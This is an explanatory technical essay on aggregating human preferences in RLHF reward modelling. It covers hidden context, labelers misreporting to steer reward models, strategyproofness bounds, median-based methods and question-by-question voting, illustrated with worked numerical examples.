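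Even with hidden context, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by average utility if each response's utility varies around its average in the same way, independently of the others. Otherwise it may rank them differently, even when a majority prefers the response with the higher average in every pair. In one of the paper's examples, 60% of people value response a at 10 and the rest value it at 0, 90% value b at 3 and the rest value it at 1, and everyone values c at 2. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2. But b wins 65% of its comparisons and a wins 60%, so b gets the highest reward.

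Their proposed remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each response a range of possible scores. In one version, the model learns an average m(y) and a spread s(y) for each response and sets the chance that a labeler prefers y to z at

Φ((m(y) − m(z)) / √(s(y)² + s(z)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version learns probabilities for ten evenly spaced scores. A wide range is a warning that something hidden may be affecting the labels.

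The main experiment used Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons, in which some labelers judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The prompts tended to reveal which standard applied, so Siththaranjan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. They then trained reward models based on Llama 2 and tested them on 187 pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

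| Reward model, trained on both kinds of label | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Average and spread | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Average and spread, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten scores | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten scores, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious versions judge each response by the 1st percentile of its predicted scores. This caution accounted for all of the improvement, since both new models did worse than the standard one when they judged responses by average score. The models' outputs also reflected the mixture of standards. In the average-and-spread version, the visible text explained 53% of the variation in scores on the mixed data, compared with 89% for helpfulness labels alone and 77% for harmlessness labels alone.

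This is decent evidence that the method can detect a conflict between two standards. It is weaker evidence about disagreement between people, because the experiment created the conflict by relabeling, and GPT-3.5 matched the original labels only 63% of the time even when applying the same standard. The experiment also measured only which response the reward models scored higher, and didn't train a chatbot with those models.

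Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic procedure that uses only comparisons, including this one, can recover average utility in general. A wide range could reflect either disagreement or carelessness, since the method treats both as hidden context. The method also leaves labelers with an incentive to misreport, and the cautious version may add a new one. A group that wants to block a response could try to widen its range by rating it falsely low, so that the developer would penalize it as controversial.

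## One dishonest labeler among many, and what full protection costs

If the records show who gave each label, a developer can estimate a separate reward function for each labeler instead of pooling everyone's comparisons, then choose the policy that is best for the group by a stated standard. This avoids an accidental Borda vote, but Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that labelers can still gain by lying under two published methods of this kind. Under one of them, a single liar can destroy almost all of the group's welfare. They also prove that a rule that gives nobody a reason to lie may have to give up most of that welfare.

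As before, each labeler's utility from a response is a weighted sum of its known features. The developer wants to maximize social welfare, which in this section means the average utility of the k labelers:

W(π) = (1/k) · (u₁(π) + … + u_k(π))

where uᵢ(π) is labeler i's expected utility from policy π.

### Canceling out another labeler

Pessimistic Social Welfare, which Zhong and colleagues proposed in 2024, estimates each labeler's weights from their answers and picks the policy with the highest average utility. When the data leave the weights uncertain, it scores each policy using the least favorable weights that still fit the data. With enough data, the uncertainty disappears and the method maximizes average utility.

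Kleine Buening and colleagues give an example with two labelers, presented here with invented names and features. Ann cares only about brevity and Ben only about warmth, so their weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Response a scores 1/2 on both features. Response b scores 3/4 on brevity and 0 on warmth. Ann then falsely reports the weights (1, −1), as if she disliked warmth as much as she likes brevity.

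| | Response a | Response b |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's true utility | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Ben's true utility | 1/2 | 0 |
| True average | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Ann's utility according to her false report | 0 | 3/4 |
| Average according to the reports | 1/4 | 3/8 |

If both are honest, the method picks a. After Ann's lie it picks b, which raises her utility from 1/2 to 3/4 and lowers Ben's from 1/2 to 0.

The lie works because it cancels Ben's report. Adding (1, −1) to (0, 1) gives (1, 0), Ann's true weights, so the method now maximizes Ann's utility alone, whatever responses are available. In a larger group, a labeler who knew everyone else's weights could do the same by reporting their own weights minus the sum of the others', if the method accepted numbers that large.

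Ann's false answers wouldn't look strange. Under the Bradley-Terry model, she would choose b over a in 56% of comparisons if she answered according to her true weights, and in 68% if she used her false ones. More data wouldn't help, since the example already assumes that the method estimates the reported weights perfectly.

MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues also proposed in 2024, instead looks for the policy that gives the worst-off labeler the highest utility. Suppose Ben now values brevity and warmth equally, with weights (1/2, 1/2), and everything else stays the same. Response a is worth 1/2 to each of them, while b is worth 3/4 to Ann and 3/8 to Ben, so the method picks a. If Ann again reports (1, −1), a appears to be worth nothing to her, so the method picks b and Ann gets 3/4 instead of 1/2.

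That calculation assumes that the method must choose a single response. If it can randomize between them, it answers b with probability 4/7, which gives Ann about 0.64. She can still get the full 3/4 by reporting (1/2, −1/2). Response b then appears to be worth only 3/8 to her and response a nothing, so the method always answers b to help her. A rule that protects whoever is worst off rewards labelers for appearing badly off in this way.

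### Overstating a feature nobody cares about

Ann's first lie lowered average welfare only from 1/2 to 3/8, but Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case in which one liar does far more damage to Pessimistic Social Welfare. Here is a version with ten labelers and rounder numbers.

The features are accuracy, mentions of a product that Ann likes, and bullet points. Ann puts a weight of 1 on product mentions, and the other nine labelers each put a weight of 1 on accuracy. Nobody cares about bullet points. Response a scores 0.99 on accuracy and 0 on the rest. Response b is inaccurate but scores 0.01 on product mentions and 1 on bullet points. Ann claims to care only about bullet points, with a weight of 9.

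| | Response a | Response b |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's true utility | 0 | 0.01 |
| True utility of each other labeler | 0.99 | 0 |
| True average | 0.891 | 0.001 |
| Average according to the reports | 0.891 | 0.900 |

The method picks b. Ann gains 0.01, each of the others loses 0.99, and the group gets about a thousandth of the welfare it could have had. Ann doesn't have to claim that she dislikes accuracy, and nobody can tell from the other labelers' answers that she is indifferent to bullet points.

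The preprint defines social welfare as the average of the labelers' utilities, but its proof of this result uses their sum. The loss in the proof is nearly BL, where B is the maximum length the method allows for a weight vector and L is the maximum length of a response's feature vector. Averaged over the k labelers, the loss is nearly BL/k, or about 0.9 here instead of 9. The share of welfare lost is the same either way.

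The example also requires the method to accept a weight nine times as large as anyone else's. If the developer rescaled every labeler's weights to length 1, Ann could add at most about 0.1 to b's average, and a would win easily. But rescaling wouldn't have protected Ben from the earlier lie, because Ann could have reported roughly (0.45, −0.89), which has length 1, and still gotten b. Rescaling also prevents honest labelers from showing that they care more than others do.

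### The price of a rule nobody can manipulate

A developer might respond by requiring a fully strategyproof rule. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under any such rule, average welfare in some cases is at most about 1/k of the best possible, where k is the number of labelers. That limit is 10% for ten labelers and 1% for a hundred. If the best response is worth nearly 1 to everyone, the loss in average welfare is about (k − 1)/k, and collecting more comparisons from each labeler doesn't reduce it.

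The proof turns training into an election and then applies the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. It starts with rules that choose a single response without using chance. Take one prompt with m possible responses, where m is at least four, and give each response a feature of its own. Labelers' weights can then express any ranking. For each voter's ranking, create a labeler whose utilities are

- 1 for the response in first place;
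- 1 − δ for the response in second place;
- δ · (m − j) for the response in place j, from third place down.

Here δ is a tiny positive number, so each labeler likes two responses almost equally and gets almost nothing from the rest. We apply the training rule to these labelers and declare the response it selects the winner.

This procedure takes rankings and produces a winner, so it is a voting rule. If a voter could gain by submitting a false ranking, the matching labeler could gain by reporting the weights that correspond to that ranking. A strategyproof training rule therefore yields a strategyproof voting rule. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem then implies that either at most two responses can ever win, or one fixed labeler is a dictator.

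If only two responses can ever win, every labeler might rank two other responses at the top. The winner can then be worth almost nothing to anyone, even though a response worth 1 to every labeler was available.

If there is a dictator, the damaging case is one in which the dictator slightly prefers a response that everyone else ranks last. With ten labelers, four responses and δ = 0.01, the utilities are:

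| Response | Dictator | Each of the other nine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1 | 0 | 0.100 |
| a₂ | 0.99 | 1 | 0.999 |
| a₃ | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.892 |
| a₄ | 0 | 0.01 | 0.009 |

The rule chooses a₁, which provides about a tenth of the welfare that a₂ would. The dictator gains 0.01 from this choice, while each of the other nine people loses one unit. As δ shrinks, the welfare ratio approaches 1/k.

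No strategyproof rule can guarantee more than this, and some cases are worse. If all of the dictator's utilities were a tenth as large, the rule would still choose a₁, but the group would get only about 1% of the best average welfare.

### Rules that use chance

A trained policy normally spreads its probability over several responses, so the bound must cover rules that involve chance to be of much use. Such rules can do much better in the case above. A developer who drew one of the ten labelers at random and followed that person's first choice would pick a₂ nine times in ten, giving an expected average welfare of about 0.91.

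The preprint relies on a later theorem of Gibbard's to cover these rules. As the preprint states it, a strategyproof rule that uses chance must be a mixture of dictatorships and rules that only ever choose between two particular responses. *Welfare Maximization and Truthfulness in Mechanism Design with Ordinal Preferences* (2013) adds that the probabilities in the mixture can't depend on what people report.

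The proof then needs a case where every possible dictator would choose a bad outcome for the group. Each of the ten labelers has a different favorite, worth 1 to that person and almost nothing to anyone else. All ten have the same second choice, worth nearly 1 to each of them. This shared choice gives an average welfare of nearly 1, but any dictator would choose their own favorite, which gives an average of about 0.1.

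A fixed pair might include the shared choice, so the proof allows many different responses to be the shared choice. With 400 such responses, at least one has at most a 2 in 400 chance of being chosen from a fixed pair when it is the shared choice. When that response is the shared choice, expected average welfare is at most about 0.105.

Gibbard's theorem allows more rules than this. *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting* (Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen, 2013) points out that a strategyproof rule can consult a single voter without always choosing that voter's favorite. For example, the developer could draw a labeler at random and toss a coin between that person's top two responses. This rule picks the shared choice half the time and averages about 0.55, so the preprint's example doesn't cover it. Placing several private favorites, all worth nearly 1, above the shared choice would probably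 close the gap, because no rule can give a high probability to every place in a labeler's ranking.

The bound for randomized rules also depends on having many possible responses. With four responses and no negative utilities, picking one uniformly at random always yields at least a quarter of the best average welfare, and it is strategyproof because it ignores everyone's reports. With ten labelers, a quarter exceeds the one-tenth ceiling that the bound would give.

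Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen scale each voter's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and describe a strategyproof lottery that guarantees 0.37 · m^(−3/4) of the best welfare among m options, however many people vote. This guarantee is weak for a language model because it has so many possible responses, and even 10,000 options reduce the guarantee to 0.037%. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen also prove that, with enough voters, the guarantee of any strategyproof lottery based on rankings must shrink at least as fast as m^(−2/3).

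A more serious limitation is that Gibbard's theorem covers only lotteries based purely on rankings. A training rule can also respond to how strongly people prefer one response to another, as Pessimistic Social Welfare does. In 2013, Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen described identifying all the strategyproof lotteries of this wider kind as an open problem, and *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) still does. The 1/k bound therefore holds for rules that choose one response without chance, but the preprint's argument doesn't establish it for every lottery. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen prove a much milder ceiling for all strategyproof lotteries, at 94% of the best welfare.

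### What the worst case implies for ordinary data

The preprint's abstract says that any strategyproof method must perform k times worse than the best policy. The abstract of the version that Kleine Buening and colleagues published at NeurIPS 2025 adds the important qualification "in the worst case". A damaging set of preferences exists for every strategyproof rule the bound covers, but the bound doesn't predict the loss on a particular dataset. If the dictator in the earlier table had shared the others' preference for a₂, following the dictator would have caused no loss.

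Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated linear preferences from four datasets of real choices, on kidney allocation, charitable food distribution, trolley problems and responses from language models. They then calculated the welfare from drawing one person at random and following that person's preferences. This rule has no worst-case guarantee in their model, yet it lost only a limited share of the best welfare on all four datasets, and it lost less where majorities were larger. The language-model data came from 2,387 annotators, for whom a ceiling of 1/k would be about 0.04%, so the worst case was a poor guide to the actual loss.

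These results depend on how well a few features capture what people want. For the language-model data, Wojtowicz and colleagues used 15 features and did not claim that 15 are enough in practice. They also treated the estimated preferences as honest, so the experiment measures what is lost by protecting against manipulation, but not how much manipulation the protection would prevent.

The number of features also affects the theory. The proof of the 1/k bound gives every response its own feature so that labelers can hold any ranking. If thousands of responses share 15 features, many rankings become impossible, and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem may no longer apply. Wojtowicz and colleagues similarly note that linear preferences permit more strategyproof rules than the classical theorems allow.

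The examples of successful lies are worst cases too, since Ann had to know roughly what the other labelers' weights were to choose a lie that would work. If everyone would answer honestly anyway, maximizing average welfare gives the best result, and a strategyproof rule reduces welfare without any benefit. Whether to use one depends on how much the labelers disagree and how likely they are to lie, and the theorems don't measure either.

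Full strategyproofness also forbids even a trivial gain from lying. In the dictator's table, if a rule chose a₂, the dictator could gain at most 0.01 by lying, and a developer might accept that. The bound doesn't rule out approximately strategyproof methods. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose one, which takes medians of the labelers' weights and requires further assumptions about the features.

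## Taking the median of labelers' reward models

Kleine Buening and colleagues call their method Pessimistic Median of MLEs, where an MLE is a maximum likelihood estimate. The method keeps the assumption that a labeler's utility is a weighted sum of d known features of a response. It works on a fixed dataset in which each of k labelers has answered n comparisons, and it has four steps:

1. Fit a separate Bradley-Terry model to each labeler's answers. For labeler i, this gives the weights θ̂ᵢ that make the recorded answers most probable.
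2. Surround each estimate with a confidence set Cᵢ, which contains all the weights that remain plausible after n answers.
3. Choose one weight vector from each Cᵢ and take the median feature by feature, so that the combined weight on brevity is the middle one of the labelers' weights on brevity. Repeating this for every possible choice gives a set M of possible medians.
4. Score each policy by the lowest value that any median in M assigns to it, and choose the policy with the highest score.

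If z(π) is the average feature vector of policy π's responses, the last step is to

maximize min { θ · z(π) : θ in M }

The confidence set Cᵢ contains every θ for which

√((θ − θ̂ᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ (θ − θ̂ᵢ)) ≤ f, where f is roughly √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

The matrix Σᵢ measures how much the paired responses shown to labeler i differed on each feature. With probability at least 1 − δ, every labeler's set contains the weights that produced their answers.

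Taking the median stops Ann's most damaging earlier lie from working. She claimed to put a weight of 9 on bullet points, but the other nine labelers put 0 on them, so the median is 0 whatever she claims, and the accurate response wins.

### A majority vote on each feature

A median of single numbers resists exaggeration, as in the example of three ratings on a line, but a policy has many features. Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore assume that the average feature vectors of the available policies fill a hyperrectangle, a box in d dimensions. If every feature runs from −1 to 1, for example, each combination of values in that range must be the average feature vector of some policy. The developer can then set one feature without affecting the others.

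With perfect estimates, each confidence set is a single point, so there is only one median vector, μ. The method maximizes μ₁z₁ + … + μ_d z_d, so it sets feature j to 1 if μⱼ is positive and to −1 if μⱼ is negative. If the number of labelers is odd and none is indifferent to feature j, μⱼ is positive exactly when more than half of them put a positive weight on it. The method therefore sets each feature by a majority vote on the sign of its weight, regardless of how large the labelers' weights are.

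Majority voting between two options is strategyproof, so a labeler can't gain by lying about a single feature. Since the features don't constrain each other, lying about several at once doesn't help either.

When the number of labelers is even, the median is usually halfway between the two middle values, which lets a labeler gain by misreporting. For example, if two labelers' weights are 0.1 and −0.5, the median is −0.2, but the first labeler can make it positive by reporting 1. To prevent this, the developer would have to decide in advance whether to use the upper or the lower of the two middle values, which the preprint doesn't discuss.

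The box assumption is hard to satisfy. It holds if the responses to each prompt differ on only one feature, because the policy can then set each feature independently. But if the responses to a single prompt differ on 15 features, the assumption requires a response at every corner of the box, which means 32,768 responses. The assumption also rules out the construction behind the 1/k bound, where each response has its own feature and making one response more likely makes others less likely.

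When features conflict, labelers can manipulate the median even if the estimates are perfect. Suppose the only available responses are a brief one, which scores 1 on brevity and 0 on warmth, and a warm one, which scores 0 on brevity and 1 on warmth.

| | Weight on brevity | Weight on warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Cara | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Dev | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Eve | 1 | 0.6 |
| Median | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The method picks the warm response. If Cara claims a weight of 1 on brevity, the median weight on brevity rises to 1 and the method picks the brief response, which she prefers.

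The argument for honesty also requires the policy to reach a corner of the box. In ordinary RLHF, a KL penalty keeps the policy from getting there, so the size of the median matters as well as its sign. Suppose three labelers have weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 on a feature that is 1 for response A and −1 for response B. If the developer trains on the median with β = 1, and the starting model gives both responses equal probability, the system answers A 65% of the time. The labeler at 0.1 can raise this to 73% by reporting 1, which moves the median to 0.5. Kleine Buening and colleagues leave restricted policy classes to future work.

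### What a labeler can still gain

Real estimates come from a limited number of noisy answers, and a labeler can then gain by exaggerating even inside the box. Suppose three labelers have weights of 0.1, 0.3 and −1 on a single feature, and the estimates happen to be exact, but the data only determine each weight to within 0.2. The median could then be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.3, so the feature could be good or bad. The method chooses a policy with an average of 0 on the feature, because any other policy has a negative worst-case value.

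If the first labeler answers as though their weight were 0.5, the possible medians range from 0.1 to 0.5. The method then sets the feature to 1, and the labeler's utility rises from 0 to 0.1. This manipulation works only for a labeler whose weight is small compared with the margin of error, and such a labeler has little to gain.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove a general limit of this kind. With probability at least 1 − δ, labeler i's gain from misreporting is at most

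C · κᵢ · √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

where C is a constant. Apart from the logarithm, the limit shrinks as √(d/n), so four times as many comparisons per labeler cut it in half.

The factor κᵢ describes how well labeler i's comparisons cover what a policy might do. It is the largest value of √(z(π)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ z(π)) over all policies, and a smaller value means better coverage. For a single feature that runs from −1 to 1, κᵢ is 0.5 if the paired responses always differ by 2 on that feature. If they always differ by only 0.2, κᵢ is 5 and the limit is ten times as high. A labeler can't change κᵢ by lying, because it depends on the responses they saw, not on their answers.

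This guarantee requires the dataset to cover every policy well, whereas guarantees for training on a fixed dataset usually require good coverage of only the best policy. The stronger requirement is needed because a lie might steer training towards any policy. Kleine Buening and colleagues add that a developer could settle for the weaker property that honesty is approximately the best response when everyone else is honest. The dataset would then only need to cover the policy that honest answers produce.

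The limit can be much larger than √(d/n) suggests. A corner of the box lies √d from its center, so even if the comparisons vary equally and independently on every feature, κᵢ scales with √d and the limit scales with d/√n. The constant C also contains the factor 2 + exp(LB) + exp(−LB), where L and B are the maximum lengths of the feature and weight vectors. This factor is about 5 when LB is 1 and about 150 when LB is 5. It grows because a labeler who almost always chooses the same response reveals little about how strongly they prefer it. The result is therefore more useful for showing how quickly the incentive to lie shrinks as n grows than for predicting its size.

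### Welfare and the number of comparisons

Even if everyone answers honestly, the median may lead to a policy with lower social welfare, which here again means the average of the labelers' utilities. Kleine Buening and colleagues bound the loss, compared with the best policy, by

C₁ · √(d · log(k/δ) / k) + C₂ · k · √((d + log(k/δ)) / n) · κ*

where κ* measures how well the data cover the best policy, for the labeler whose data cover it worst. The part with C₁ comes from using a median when welfare depends on the mean, and it falls as the number of labelers grows. The part with C₂ comes from errors in the estimates, and it rises in proportion to k.

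These two parts make conflicting demands. A developer who recruits ten times as many labelers to reduce the first needs about a hundred times as many comparisons from each of them to keep the second where it was. The total number of comparisons is then a thousand times as large. With 15 features, and leaving out the constants, logarithms and coverage, the figures are:

| Labelers | √(d/k) | Comparisons per labeler for k√(d/n) = 0.1 | Total comparisons |
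|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.22 | 150,000 | 1.5 million |
| 100 | 0.39 | 15 million | 1.5 billion |
| 1,000 | 0.12 | 1.5 billion | 1.5 trillion |

No developer could collect that much data, but the method may not need it. The factor k arises because the proof replaces the labelers' estimates one at a time and adds up k possible shifts in the median. Adding them up looks too cautious, because a developer who knows each labeler's weight on a feature to within 0.1 also knows the median to within 0.1, however many labelers there are. A sharper proof might replace k with a factor that depends on the number of features.

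The preprint's other results also leave room for improvement. For a single labeler, the bound matches those already known for training on a fixed dataset. For k labelers with identical preferences, the term containing C₁ disappears, but the factor k remains, even though they have no disagreement to resolve. According to the preprint, no method can guarantee a worst-case loss below the order of √(d/n), which doesn't grow with k. Similar bounds apply when a policy takes a sequence of actions instead of giving one response.

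There is no experimental evidence on how loose the bounds are. The preprint is theoretical and contains no experiments, and the abstract Kleine Buening and colleagues published at NeurIPS 2025 mentions none. The preprint's description of the algorithm also doesn't explain how to compute the lowest value over all possible medians, which a developer would need to know to try the algorithm.

### A weak majority and a strong minority

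The median ignores how strongly labelers feel, so it can choose the worse policy even with perfect estimates. Suppose three labelers put weights of 0.1, 0.1 and −1 on a single feature that runs from −1 to 1. The first two like it slightly and the third strongly dislikes it. The table compares taking the median of the reported weights with taking their mean.

| Rule and reports | Combined weight | Feature under the chosen policy | True average welfare |
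|---|---|---|---|
| Median, all honest | 0.1 | 1 | −0.27 |
| Mean, all honest | −0.27 | −1 | 0.27 |
| Mean, one labeler reports 1 instead of 0.1 | 0.03 | 1 | −0.27 |

The mean picks the better policy if everyone is honest, but one of the first two labelers can flip it by exaggerating. That labeler gains 0.2, while the third loses 2. The median can't be flipped in this way, but it gives the bad result from the start. In this case a developer would do at least as well with the mean, even if that labeler is certain to lie. (The third labeler could also exaggerate to win the feature back, and the outcome would then depend on how large a weight the method accepts.)

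Adding more labelers doesn't solve this problem, although the welfare bound implies that it does. If two-thirds of a large population have a weight of 0.1 and one-third have a weight of −1, the mean settles at about −0.27 and the median at 0.1 as the developer samples more people. The difference stays at about 0.37, so the loss of welfare remains.

The error is in the preprint's lemma stating that the median and mean of the labelers' weights approach each other as k grows. The lemma assumes only that the weights are independent draws from a distribution without heavy tails, which is true of this population. Its proof that the median is unlikely to exceed the population mean by t requires that fewer than half of all labelers have weights exceeding the mean by t. This must hold for every positive t, and a matching condition must hold below the mean, so the population's median and mean must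 be equal. Here, two-thirds of the population have weights that exceed the mean by 0.37.

The convergence claim therefore needs an extra assumption. One sufficient assumption is that people's weights on each feature are spread symmetrically around their mean, with many people near the middle. The policy itself requires less than the lemma does, because with perfect estimates the median and the mean lead to the same policy whenever they have the same sign on every feature. But a developer can't safely check whether the signs match from the reports, because exaggeration distorts the reported mean. The abstract of the NeurIPS version repeats the convergence claim and mentions only assumptions about policy coverage.

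For the same reason, exaggeration can make the method's result worse for the group, although Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that it can't. They reason that a labeler has no reason to reverse the sign of a weight, and that a larger weight only makes the correct sign clearer. In the earlier example with weights of 0.1, 0.3 and −1, exaggeration moved the feature from 0 to 1. This lowered average welfare from 0 to −0.2 because the majority's sign was wrong for the group.

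### Medians in several dimensions

A median taken feature by feature can also produce weights that represent none of the labelers. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), whose feature-by-feature median is (0, 0, 0). If these are three labelers' weights, each labeler cares about a different feature, but the median gives every feature zero weight.

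The result is worse if each labeler slightly dislikes the other two features, with a weight of −0.01 on each. The median is then negative on all three features, so the method sets them all to −1. Every labeler gets a utility of −0.98, although setting them all to 1 would give everyone 0.98. No labeler can improve on this alone, but two can by trading votes. If the first two both claim to like features one and two, the method sets those features to 1 and each of these labelers gets a utility of 1. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite a 2015 proof by Sui and Boutilier that the feature-by-feature median is strategyproof against individuals but not against groups.

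El-Mhamdi and colleagues study an alternative, the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total straight-line distance to the reported vectors. For (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), it is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The geometric median is always a weighted average of the reports, so if every labeler's weights rank one response above another, the combined weights do too. The feature-by-feature median doesn't guarantee this. But with a single feature, the geometric median is the ordinary median, so in the 0.1, 0.1 and −1 example it is also 0.1, the majority's weak preference.

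El-Mhamdi and colleagues explain the geometric median as a tug-of-war. Each person pulls the result towards their own vector with a force of 1, however far away that vector is, and the result settles where the pulls cancel. Because extreme reports pull no harder than moderate ones, even a coordinated minority can't move the result wherever it wants.

People can still gain by changing the direction in which their report pulls the result. Suppose the result moves four times as easily on political slant as on humor, because people's views on slant are more spread out. A voter's target is far from the result, and equally far on slant and humor. If a full pull on slant would move the result one unit, an honest report, which splits the pull evenly between slant and humor, moves it 0.63 units towards the target. A report that points mostly along slant moves it 0.73 units towards the target.

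To measure such gains, El-Mhamdi and colleagues call a rule α-strategyproof if an honest report leaves the result at most 1 + α times as far from the voter's target as the best lie would. They prove that the geometric median isn't α-strategyproof for any α. They expect strong incentives to lie to be rare in practice, because the worst cases arise when everyone else's vectors fall almost on a line and the voter's target is in a very particular place.

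With many voters, the geometric median is very likely to be approximately α-strategyproof if the others' vectors are independent draws from a smooth distribution in at least five dimensions. Let Λ be the median's resistance to movement in the direction where it is hardest to move, divided by its resistance in the direction where it is easiest to move. Then α lies between (1 + Λ)/(2√Λ) − 1 and Λ − 1. For Λ = 4 this is between 0.25 and 3, and for Λ = 100 it is between about 4 and 99.

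This suggests a vicious circle. Voters gain by concentrating on the most polarized issue, which makes the reports look even more polarized and gives everyone else a stronger incentive to do the same. El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn that voters could end up ignoring every other issue.

They tested the effect of polarization in one small simulation, with 500,000 random two-dimensional vectors and 5,000 strategic voters who shared a target. The strategic voters gained more when the random vectors were more stretched in one direction. The simulation used no human feedback or trained model, and its strategic voters acted as a bloc, so it illustrates the theory more than it tests how labelers would behave.

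These results also measure a voter's success by how close the combined vector is to their own, rather than by the final policy. When estimates are perfect and the set of policies is a box, a labeler doesn't care how far the combined weights are from their own, as long as each weight has the same sign. The α guarantee therefore doesn't directly apply to RLHF.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues propose rescaling the space before taking the geometric median, so that people pull less strongly along polarized issues. With the right scaling, a voter in a large group would have almost no reason to lie. But the right scaling depends on how much that voter cares about each issue, and they leave open whether it always exists and how to compute it. Switching to another rule may not help either. They cite a 1984 result by Kim and Roush that, in two dimensions, the only continuous strategyproof rules that treat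 everyone alike are generalized feature-by-feature medians.

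## Voting question by question, and following one labeler at random

The median method can be manipulated when features conflict, as when Cara got the brief response by exaggerating how much she valued brevity. In a direct vote between the brief response and the warm one, she would not have needed to lie, because she and Eve both prefer the brief one and would have outvoted Dev.

Wojtowicz and colleagues build a theory around votes of this kind. They describe a trained system by the choices it will make between two options, such as which of two patients gets a kidney or which of two responses a user sees. Here, a question means one such choice. In the first version of their paper, from August 2026, they wrote that misreporting isn't a major issue for chatbots yet but will probably matter more as algorithms make more consequential decisions.

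### Impact vectors

As before, a person's utility is a weighted sum of known features, and person n has weights θₙ. For question z, let α_z be the first option's features minus the second's. Person n then gains α_z · θₙ if the system chooses the first option instead of the second. The system has its own weights θ and chooses the first option with probability σ(α_z · θ), where σ is the logistic function.

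Wojtowicz and colleagues measure welfare against a system that tosses a coin on every question. Person n's welfare is

Uₙ(θ) = E[(α_z · θₙ) · (σ(α_z · θ) − 1/2)]

where the average is over the questions that the system will face in use. Since θₙ is the same in every term, it can be taken outside the average:

Uₙ(θ) = θₙ · ψ(θ), with ψ(θ) = E[α_z · (σ(α_z · θ) − 1/2)]

The vector ψ, the system's impact, measures how much more of each feature the system delivers, on average, than coin tosses would. Doubling the impact doubles each person's welfare, whereas doubling the system's weights does not. Each person is equally well off under two systems with the same impact.

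Suppose a system faces two questions equally often, and the features are brevity and warmth. On the first question, one option is 4 units briefer and equally warm, so α is (4, 0). On the second, one option is 4 units warmer but 2 units less brief, so α is (−2, 4). A system that always chooses the briefer option on the first question and the warmer option on the second has an impact of (0.5, 1). The other three consistent ways of answering have impacts of (1.5, −1), (−1.5, 1) and (−0.5, −1).

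If a system sometimes chooses one option and sometimes the other, its impact falls between these points, so the feasible impacts fill the parallelogram with them as corners. With more questions, the shape has more corners, but it always contains the straight line between any two of its points. It is also symmetric around zero, the impact of choosing by coin toss, because reversing every choice reverses the impact.

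Three people will use this system:

| | Weights on brevity and warmth | First question | Second question | Favorite impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finn | (1, 0) | Brief option | Other option | (1.5, −1) |
| Gita | (−0.5, 0.5) | Other option | Warm option | (−1.5, 1) |
| Hugo | (0.5, 0.5) | Brief option | Warm option | (0.5, 1) |

Average welfare is highest at (0.5, 1), which is worth 0.5 to Finn, 0.25 to Gita and 0.75 to Hugo.

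### What each person can reach

If the developer maximizes the average of the reported utilities, Finn can do better by falsely claiming weights of (3, 0). This moves the impact to (1.5, −1), which is worth 1.5 to him.

Wojtowicz and colleagues define a person's option set under a rule as all the expected impacts that person could bring about by varying their own report while everyone else's reports stay fixed. The set works like a menu. They adapt a 1990 result by Salvador Barberà and Bezalel Peleg to prove that a rule is strategyproof exactly when every person always gets their favorite item from a menu that depends only on the other people's reports.

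If the menu is fixed and an honest report gets a person their favorite item on it, lying can only get them another item from that menu, which is no better. Conversely, if a rule is strategyproof, an honest report does at least as well as any other, so it gets the person the best item they can reach. The rule that maximizes average utility fails this test because (1.5, −1) is on Finn's menu but his honest report doesn't get it for him.

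Majority voting on each question passes. Gita and Hugo disagree on the first question and agree on the warm option for the second, so Finn decides only the first. His menu is (0.5, 1) and (−1.5, 1), worth 0.5 and −1.5 to him, and voting honestly gets him the better one. Gita decides only the second question, because Finn and Hugo agree on the first. Her menu is (0.5, 1) and (1.5, −1), and voting honestly gets her the better one too. Hugo can reach all four corners, because Finn and Gita disagree on both questions.

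The menu result gives a test for rules but not a way to design one. Designing one is hard because the developer deploys a single system, which has to be everyone's favorite from their own menu at the same time.

### Voting on each question

One large family of rules meets this requirement. Each person votes +1 for the first option or −1 for the second, and a function f_z turns the votes on question z into a number between −1 and 1. The system then chooses the first option with probability (1 + f_z)/2. The function must satisfy two conditions:

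- a vote for the first option never lowers f_z;
- if everyone votes the same way, that option wins for certain.

Majority voting is one example. The developer could also require a two-thirds majority for a risky option, or give doctors more weight on medical questions.

Every rule in this family is strategyproof. A person's welfare is a sum over questions, and their vote on each question can only move the system towards the option they voted for or leave it unchanged. An honest vote is therefore best on each question, and an honest report of θₙ produces an honest vote on every question. The rules are also unanimous, meaning that if everyone has the same preferences, the resulting system is the best possible one for them.

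The votes must record only which option a person prefers. People therefore cannot exaggerate their ratings in the way Conitzer and colleagues described, but the rule also cannot account for how much they care.

Voting question by question doesn't require the median method's box assumption, because any answer to one question can be combined with any answer to another, even when the options involve a tradeoff between brevity and warmth.

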